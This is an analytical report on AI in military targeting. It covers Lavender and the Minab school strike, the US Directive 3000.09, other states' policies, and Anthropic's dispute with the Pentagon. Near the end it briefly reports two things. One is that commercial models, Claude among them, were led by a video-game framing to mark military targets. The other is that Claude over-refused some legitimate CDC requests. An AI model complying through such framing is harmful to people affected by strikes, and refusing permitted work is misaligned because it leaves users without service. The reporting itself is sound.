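The officers said the army began relying on Lavender about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were people affiliated with Hamas. After that, officers could treat the output almost as an order and did not have to look at the raw intelligence. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

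At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Ten officers could finish in less than three eight-hour days. If one name in ten across the whole list was wrong, 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

The check on a person's sex relied on the absence of women from the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. But one officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check could not catch that, and the army would then bomb the wrong man at home with his family.

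The test of the sample also proved less than the army seems to have assumed. The sample of 300 names was large enough, since chance alone would move a result of 90% by only three or four percentage points either way. But the test measured the list at only one threshold, and B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower ratings, who at times included police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had also included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to mark people like them.

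Even a perfect sample could only have shown Lavender's overall accuracy, while an analyst's independent examination is supposed to establish whether it is right about a particular man. One officer defended skipping that examination for junior militants, arguing that in wartime nobody has time to build a case against each of them.

Approval could also come long before the strike. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked marked people and alerted an officer when they seemed to have gone home. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Abraham also reports that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time whether the target was there.

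### Which account to believe

The officers are anonymous and spoke to one journalist. Fortune (2024) and many other outlets repeated the story, which does not corroborate it. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the London defence think tank RUSI points out that nobody can fully verify such claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

Still, the testimony is fairly credible. The six had first-hand experience, and some of them defended what they described, which makes it less likely that they invented it to embarrass the army. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", an Israeli officer who ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit. Yoav described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed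 that people make the final decisions.

The lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist, unless the army had dropped the tool or means something narrow by "predict". The IDF's description of its rules is easier to accept, because its standing procedure may well have required an independent examination while officers under pressure did much less. But the officers said the army had authorised the shortcut, so this doesn't completely reconcile the accounts.

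Logs of how long each reviewer had a file open and how many suggestions reviewers rejected could settle much of this. The IDF presumably has at least some of these logs.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The tools could do this if analysts used the time saved to examine each target more carefully. RUSI thinks the evidence suggests the IDF used them to work faster instead, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce more targets.

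In both accounts, people made the most important choices. They decided what counted as a Hamas operative, where to set the threshold and how many civilians a strike could kill. If the officers are right, a human approved every strike, but the IDF did not meet its declared limit, which was that an analyst would independently examine every target.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The main American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that the US military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war as head of Central Command,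 said AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of information, but humans kept the final say on what to attack and when.

Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about one target every 86 seconds. The figure is easy to misread as the time somebody spent on each decision. That time depends on how many people shared the work:

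time per target = number of reviewers × time each one works ÷ number of targets

If one person had reviewed all 1,000 targets during those 24 hours without a break, they would have had 86 seconds per target. Ten people dividing the targets would have had over 14 minutes for each, and a hundred would have had 2.4 hours. If two people had to check every target separately, these times would halve.

The reviewers also didn't have to check every target that day, because buildings and bases don't move and planners can approve them beforehand. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that officials reassessed and approved more than a thousand potential targets within days, a process that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. If, say, 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day for four days, they would have had about 58 minutes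 per target, which is enough to look at recent satellite pictures and notice a playground.

A commander who had to approve all 1,000 targets in the same four days would have had less than three minutes for each. More analysts would have allowed more time for analysis, but not for his approval. "A human approved it" could refer to an analyst's hour-long review or to the commander's much shorter one, and the US has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

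The Pentagon's best-known assurance came in June 2026, when an official told Bloomberg, in an article that NDTV republished, that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was answering questions about a revision of US targeting doctrine, not about the strikes on Iran. The revision describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it.

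The assurance is probably true of those strikes, since nobody has produced evidence that software ordered one. But it covers only "critical" decisions, which the official did not define. Ordering a missile launch is surely critical, but leaving an old entry in a database was apparently critical at Minab too, although it may not look like a critical decision.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, around 120 of them children. The Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

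The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published the full results. Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, and other outlets have repeated their account. The officials described a series of preventable mistakes.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that by 2017, satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military when the war began.

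Several checks could have caught the error. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the Pentagon had cut the staff of the teams that map where civilians are and suggest less harmful ways to attack, and no one from those teams reviewed the site. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Maven had also shortened the preparation of target lists, including the check that each target suited the aims of the operation, from hours of staff work to minutes.

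The officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so here. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Both sides may be right. Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it while its users wrongly assumed that it had checked the intelligence. Palantir, in that case, would have assumed that the users had checked it themselves.

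The evidence does not show that AI chose the school. No published finding shows that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated targets in the war, but that doesn't establish that it proposed the school. The false classification was years old and came from people who had failed to update a database. Planners using paper files could have repeated it.

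There is better support for a weaker claim, that AI made the mistake harder to catch. Maven helped the military prepare a very large list in a very short time, and some users apparently thought it had done the checking for them. But this rests on anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry, and the sources may prefer to blame software, staffing cuts or political pressure rather than their own colleagues. A slower review also might not have saved the school, since people reviewed the building again after 2019 without correcting the main database.

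A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. That finding does not depend on what Maven did. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the finding.

If Cooper's description of the process is accurate, a human approved the attack on the school. Human approval failed because the approver had the wrong information, much as the crew of the Gettysburg did when it fired at friendly jets. Another approval would have helped little unless that approver had checked a source other than the database, such as a current photograph or a public map.

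Software could do some of that checking. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps. These are sensible uses of software, because it can check every target on a list of a thousand without getting tired. The risk is that staff who expected Maven to catch errors before it had such tools will now rely on it even more.

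### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building the Digital Targeting Web, a broader system than a program for ranking targets. It is meant to connect what *Building the Digital Targeting Web*, by the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, calls "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". For example, a drone might spot a missile launcher, a headquarters might decide to attack it, and whichever ship, aircraft or artillery battery is best placed might then fire.

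RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* stresses that the Web is a way of joining up many systems, not a single product. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports that the first elements are due in 2026 and compares the Web with DELTA, a Ukrainian network. Ukraine's digital ministry credits DELTA with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. That would be one every 43 seconds, though here too the rate does not measure how long anyone considered each target.

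The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, written for companies that might supply parts of the Web, lists "making decisions faster" among the problems the government wants them to solve. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill identify compressed decisions and automation as particular sources of friction in targeting.

Released Ministry of Defence documents reportedly describe the Web as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The phrase appears to reverse human approval, since the system would proceed unless a person stepped in. How much this matters depends on which step the phrase describes. It is unremarkable for moving a radar track from a ship to a headquarters, because nobody needs to approve each message. If it applied to choosing targets or firing at them, people could at most veto the system's decisions.

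According to Computer Weekly, the ministry's stated policy is that weapons that identify, select and attack targets will have human involvement. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against such weapons, calls the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a little harsh, because the policy does rule out weapons with no human involvement. But "involvement" could mean approving each target or merely switching the system on.

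The policy covers weapons but not decision support, and a network that finds a building, labels it and recommends a missile counts as decision support as long as a person orders the attack. Most of the network's work could therefore be automatic without breaching the policy. The ministry could close much of this gap by stating which steps in the Web need a person's approval and what information that person must see. If people are to step in only in exceptional cases, they also need a way to recognise those cases, and the main American database contained nothing to indicate that Minab was one.

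## What states have promised, and how the promises change

Like Britain, the United States has a short official phrase for the human role in its weapons. The phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people take the phrase to mean that.

### What the American phrase requires

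Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued DoD Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon replaced it in January 2023 because of changes in technology, in its own organisation and in the security environment, but ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the core stayed the same. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

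This wording can be read in several ways. The person exercising judgment can be an officer who orders a launch and never sees a screen. "The use of force" can mean a single shot or a whole mission. The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. It depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is and how the weapon might fail.

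*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, as writing that the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. For example, a person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

In a hypothetical case, a brigade wants to attack tanks behind a ridge. An officer checks the area for civilians, limits the drone to four square kilometres and one hour, and launches it with a target profile for tanks. The drone finds two tanks that nobody has seen and destroys both. On Sayler's reading, the officer has exercised human judgment over the use of force, although nobody approved either attack or could have stopped it. The Pentagon would class this drone as an autonomous weapon, so senior officials would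 have to approve the model before the brigade received it, and the directive would permit them to do so.

Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator, so the brigade's drone would have to stop searching when the hour was up. The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. Engineers can test all of this, but the directive sets no maximum area or duration, and a commander may intend a very large search.

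The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. This standard is reasonable because any weapon that fires carries some risk of hitting the wrong target, but it leaves officials to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable.

US Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous offensive weapons to be deployed once the right officials have approved them. Just Security thinks a natural reading is stricter, and that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any such weapon. It knows of no report that the military has deployed one, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon that it hasn't. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays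 quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore have no reliable way to learn whether officials have approved one.

### Who approves a weapon, and which weapons are exempt

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. They verify, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgment, that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

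The approving officials authorize a type of weapon rather than individual attacks. They review the weapon again only if changes, such as new algorithms, a new kind of target or a different operating environment, take it outside what they approved.

Four groups of weapons do not need these signatures:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
- defences that operators supervise and that protect bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
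- defences that operators supervise and that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jammer

The two exemptions for defences apply only to weapons that select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. Phalanx qualifies when it fires at a missile, but a sentry gun defending an air base does not if it automatically shoots people at the fence. This distinction is sensible, but equipment can have people inside it, as when Patriot batteries shot down crewed aircraft in 2003.

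A weapon with an automatic mode cannot avoid the review simply because it also has a mode that requires human approval. If the US Army bought the Super aEgis II, which has two automatic modes, three senior officials would have to approve the purchase unless the Army could show that it did not intend to use those modes. Officials running a programme must document why they think their weapon is exempt, and a working group advises them if they ask, but the three senior officials may never see the weapon.

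Under the directive, senior commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. If a unit removed the software step that makes a drone wait for its operator without that approval, it would be breaking the rules, even though the drone was properly exempt when the Army bought it. This requirement is probably the directive's best protection for a declared limit, though someone has to notice the change and report it.

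The directive's exclusions include cyber weapons, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion appears to cover Maven, because its software ranks targets but does not fire at them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring the rules closer to where many of the decisions are now made, but it would also make the senior review much bigger, since such a chain can include radars, databases and communications networks that change every week.

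### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the requirement for senior review and approval. The separate rule that weapons must allow for appropriate levels of human judgment still applies, and no official can waive the law of war.

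A waiver can get weapons to troops faster when they urgently need them. If an enemy started sending hundreds of drones at American troops every night, few people would want a promising defence to wait for a second round of approvals. But testing is also likely to be most limited, and crews least familiar with the weapon, when the need is urgent.

Congress has gradually asked to hear more about all this. Basumallik and colleagues list three requirements in successive annual defence acts:

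| Defence act for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must tell congressional committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons | Within 30 days |
| 2025 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026 | Any waiver, with the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. These requirements make it harder to loosen the rules in secret, but they don't give Congress a veto. A unit could use a weapon fielded under a waiver in combat for a month before the congressional committees heard about it.

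### The order to rewrite the directive

Several documents in 2026 pushed the Pentagon towards faster use of autonomy. Basumallik and colleagues report that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he wrote "speed wins" and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. In April the military revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance that staffs follow when they choose and attack targets. Bloomberg reported that the revised doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it.

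If the AI's actions included attacks, this would be a human veto. The doctrine describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any weapon, so it doesn't contradict the Pentagon's assurance in June that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But the military could move from requiring human approval to allowing a human veto without changing Directive 3000.09. Officials would only have to decide that a veto had become an appropriate level of human judgment.

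President Trump then ordered an update to the directive itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to keep or drop any particular human decision. The updated directive is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That protects a commander's authority over the machine, but a commander can use it to let the machine choose. Systems must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor them and their results and "take corrective action as needed". A veto would meet this definition, and so might the ability to fix a weapon's software after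 a bad strike. The memorandum also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting legal obligations.

The memorandum immediately rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024, and the guidance that accompanied it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The ban had lasted less than two years. The new memorandum called for governance rules and a classified annex within 90 days, and these could restore the ban.

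In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of Arizona questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software. He also worried that an enemy might tamper with a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident that might lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. The concern about friendly fire is hard to dismiss, because Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The concern about tampering is more speculative, but it is a good reason to test a weapon against interference before sending it abroad.

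The deadline passed, and reportedly no new directive had appeared by late September. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was reorganising to buy and use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The next day the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, among other systems, by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin work. Under the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Her account includes deadlines for naming a commander and creating careers in robotics,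 but does not mention the directive.

The 2023 text stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it. The delay might mean that officials disagree or that they are taking the analysis seriously, but there is little public evidence either way. The delay leaves the armed forces planning their next generation of autonomous weapons without knowing what rule will govern them.

### Whether programmes follow the policy

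In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a rare report on how such policies work in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different Pentagon AI project. Some projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

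Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations. Four said the requirements for their project did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, as the tenets encourage.

Ten projects cannot show how common the problems are across the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Finding risks is also what a careful team should do. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and have less force than a directive.

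The answers about monitoring are still a bad sign, because Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to watch weapons with autonomous functions for changes that call for further testing. If any of the three projects was such a weapon, its official did not know about this requirement. In 2023, the office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the remaining posts.

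### The Senate's attempt to put the rule into law

The directive is only policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. A law would be harder to change. On 10 June, five days after Trump signed his memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would turn the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

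The committee kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" but tried to give the phrase more content. Under the draft, a weapon would have to

- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or end its operation
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give its controllers adequate data for monitoring it
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

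The first three would go well beyond the present directive. Read strictly, they would rule out the brigade's drone if it searched without a radio link, because nobody could supervise it or take over after launch. They would also be hard to meet with a weapon like the CBU-105, which finishes its attack in seconds. Pentagon lawyers might read them more loosely and argue that a self-destruct timer counts as a way to end the drone's operation. Congress should settle this in the text, because the reading could determine whether such weapons are allowed.

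The duty to keep records may be the most useful, because records could settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2 in Libya. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one unit's drones kept selecting the wrong kind of truck, other units could find out before theirs did the same.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and proposed a new command for them. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited. It would also give an important role to the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, and if it does, even a good law will leave the office struggling to check whether new weapons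 work against "adaptive adversaries".

None of this was law by October, when PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* still listed the Senate bill as in committee. The National Law Review noted that only the Senate's version contained the section on the new command. Congress passes a defence act almost every year, so the autonomy rules have a better chance there than in a separate bill, but negotiators often drop or soften provisions before the final vote.

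### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

In its June 2022 policy paper on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. According to the paper, this could mean that a person supervises the weapon in real time, or that people control it by setting its operating limits in advance.

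The second option makes the British promise about as flexible as the American one. An officer who gives a drone a search area, a time limit and a target profile has set its operating limits. If the ministry considers that appropriate in the context, the drone may choose its own targets.

The government began a review in February 2026, and Al Carns, a defence minister, has spoken of removing the human when needed. Under the 2022 wording, the ministry could remove the person who approves each shot and still keep its promise of "human involvement", as long as someone had set suitable limits beforehand. A reader who took that phrase to mean human approval would see the change as a break with the policy.

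### France, China, South Korea, Israel and Turkey

The French government has promised not to field fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said that France refused to entrust decisions of life and death to a machine beyond all human control. The ministry's ethics committee made the promise more precise in 2021. It rejected weapons that could change their own rules of operation or leave the framework set by commanders, but accepted partly autonomous weapons under certain conditions. These terms could permit a drone that picks its own targets within an area set by a French officer.

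China's definition excludes even more. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five basic features of the weapons it was concerned about, including that no human intervenes at any stage, that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, and that it learns and expands its abilities in ways people do not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. China could support a ban on using these weapons, as it did in 2018, and still build drones that find and attack targets on their own, provided somebody could switch them off.

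South Korea joined the United States and Britain in proposals at Geneva to prohibit autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully and to regulate others. The proposals do not require human approval for every attack. Israel has emphasised human judgment and opposed a new treaty. Turkey has supported human control in general terms. South Korea, Israel and Turkey all have companies that sell weapons with automatic modes or target recognition, and none of these positions would clearly force a company to remove those features.

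The table compares the positions. "None stated" means that the position does not include such a rule, though the armed forces may have internal rules on the subject.

| State | Decision reserved for people | Systems covered | Exceptions | Who can waive it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not mines or cyber weapons | Four groups skip senior review | The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review | On the armed forces, until the Pentagon changes it |
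| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate" involvement, which can come before launch | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | None stated | None stated | As policy, which ministers can change |
| France | Setting the framework within which a weapon acts | Lethal weapons | Partly autonomous weapons, under conditions | None stated | As policy |
| China | At least the ability to intervene or stop the weapon | Only weapons with the features China listed | Development, in its 2018 support for a ban on use | None stated | As a diplomatic position |
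| South Korea | No single decision | Autonomous weapons | None stated | None stated | As a diplomatic position |
| Israel | Human judgment, at an unspecified level | Autonomous weapons | None stated | None stated | As a diplomatic position |
| Turkey | Human control, in general terms | Autonomous weapons | None stated | None stated | As a diplomatic position |

The American entry has the most exceptions because the Pentagon has published the most detail. A country with no stated exceptions may be stricter, or may have published less. None of these governments has promised in its general policy that a person will approve every attack.

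### The case for flexible wording

Governments have good reasons not to require human approval for every attack. Such a rule would work for a sentry gun but not for Trophy, while a phrase like "appropriate levels" can cover both.

One strict rule would not suit every weapon, but that doesn't mean the rule has to be vague. The US directive already describes fast defences and exempts them from senior review. A government could require human approval in general and list the weapons for which a human veto, or limits set in advance, would be enough.

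The better argument for flexibility is that such a list would go out of date. In 2012 hardly anyone would have written a rule for a cheap module that guides a drone through its last 500 metres. A general principle applies to new weapons immediately, while officials may need years to amend a list. Just Security gives the example of "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI that plans and carries out several steps by itself, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the Pentagon's current categories.

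According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have also argued that the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The jamming in Ukraine gives this argument some weight, but it supports only loosening the limit, which a government could do openly. Armed forces have a separate and fair reason to keep some settings classified, because an enemy who knew exactly when a weapon needed approval would know when to start jamming. They could still give those details to a parliamentary committee in private.

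### How practice can change while the promise stands

The main objection to flexible wording is that it can stay the same while people do less and less. An army might begin by having an operator mark every tank. After a few years, its operators might approve whole formations because the drones have become better at recognising tanks. When jamming gets worse, the army might let drones search a few square kilometres for an hour, and later a whole district for a day. At every stage a minister could truthfully say that the army exercises appropriate levels of human judgment, and nobody could tell from that statement that anything had changed.

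The American system has some defences against this. The change from approving formations to searching an area would make the drone an autonomous weapon, so the change would need senior approval, and Congress should learn of that approval in an annual report. A much larger search might need a new review. These protections come mainly from the directive's procedures and reporting laws, and very little from the phrase about human judgment.

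One way to judge such a promise is by what evidence would show that a government had broken it. If the US military fielded a non-exempt autonomous weapon without the required signatures or a waiver, an inspector with access to the files could prove it. It is much harder to see how anyone could prove that a level of human judgment was not "appropriate", unless nobody made any decision at all. The British phrase has the same weakness. At Geneva, the United States and Russia insisted on changes that weakened the text, including removing references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Engineers can at least try to measure both of those qualities.

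Governments could keep the general phrase and add a minimum for each class of weapon. For loitering munitions, a ministry might state that a person will choose each target vehicle, or that no search will last longer than 30 minutes or cover a town. It could publish the minimum without revealing frequencies, software or tactics. If it later wanted two-hour searches, it would have to change the published limit, and people could ask why.

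An annual review of Directive 3000.09 would give the Pentagon a chance to publish figures like these and correct them as the technology changes. The Pentagon could also use the review to relax them, under a presidential order that treats unnecessary barriers to deployment as a problem and specifies no human decision that must remain.

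## Limits set by suppliers

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, but it needs a software supplier's agreement to change that supplier's terms of sale. A supplier can therefore try to set a limit that the armed forces do not want. In 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, insisted on such a limit for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by trying to exclude the company from military work.

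### From a published rule to a remedy

A supplier usually starts by publishing a rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using Claude to build or run weapons software, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to put weapons on drones. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

The customer then accepts the rule in a contract, possibly with changes. Anthropic reserves the right to agree to different terms with a government if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate, so an army may be bound by a different rule from the public one.

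The company can then train the model to refuse certain requests and run separate software that detects forbidden requests and stops some of them. These technical blocks miss things, so the company also needs to know what its customers are doing. If it suspects a breach, it needs a remedy. Anthropic's remedies range from a warning to cutting off access.

If a drone company used Claude over the internet to write targeting software, Anthropic's monitoring might flag the requests, and its staff could close the account the same day. They could do much less if the company ran Claude on a closed military network.

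The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how it works in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

| Step | Anthropic's commercial service | Claude on the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | One policy for all users | A separate policy with fewer restrictions |
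| Contract clause | The customer accepts the policy | The companies that run the platforms accept it |
| Technical block | Training, and safeguards that can stop a request | Training, and a monitor that scores risk but cannot intervene |
| Knowledge of use | Anthropic monitors for breaches | Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Remedy | Warning, throttling, suspension or termination | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered |

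Lin called the Pentagon's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon broke the policy, Anthropic would have to find out before it could go to court or refuse to supply the next model, and the model already delivered would keep working.

A supplier in this position may have to rely on what its business partners mention. According to a Pentagon official, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The official later gave this as one of his reasons for calling the company a risk. The court record doesn't show what concerned the executive, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

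Training is the one technical block that still works without the supplier's help, because it is part of the model, but it can be unreliable. In November 2026 the evaluation firm Vals AI reported that most leading commercial models marked military targets in simulated drone images when researchers simply asked them to, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did so in 73% of its responses. Some models refused at first but complied when told it was a video game, and no separate filter ever intervened. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and promised more safeguards. The reported test did not involve Claude Gov, and marking a target is only one step of an attack, but the test shows that a written ban can exist without a technical block to enforce it.

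Stronger blocks can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

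In February, Amodei (2026) explained Anthropic's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He added that such weapons need proper safeguards, which do not yet exist. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

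Anthropic could drop its reliability objection to autonomous weapons if it decides that a later model is good enough. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance rests more on democratic values, so better software would not resolve it. Anthropic also gave a reason other than reliability for refusing on weapons, telling the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

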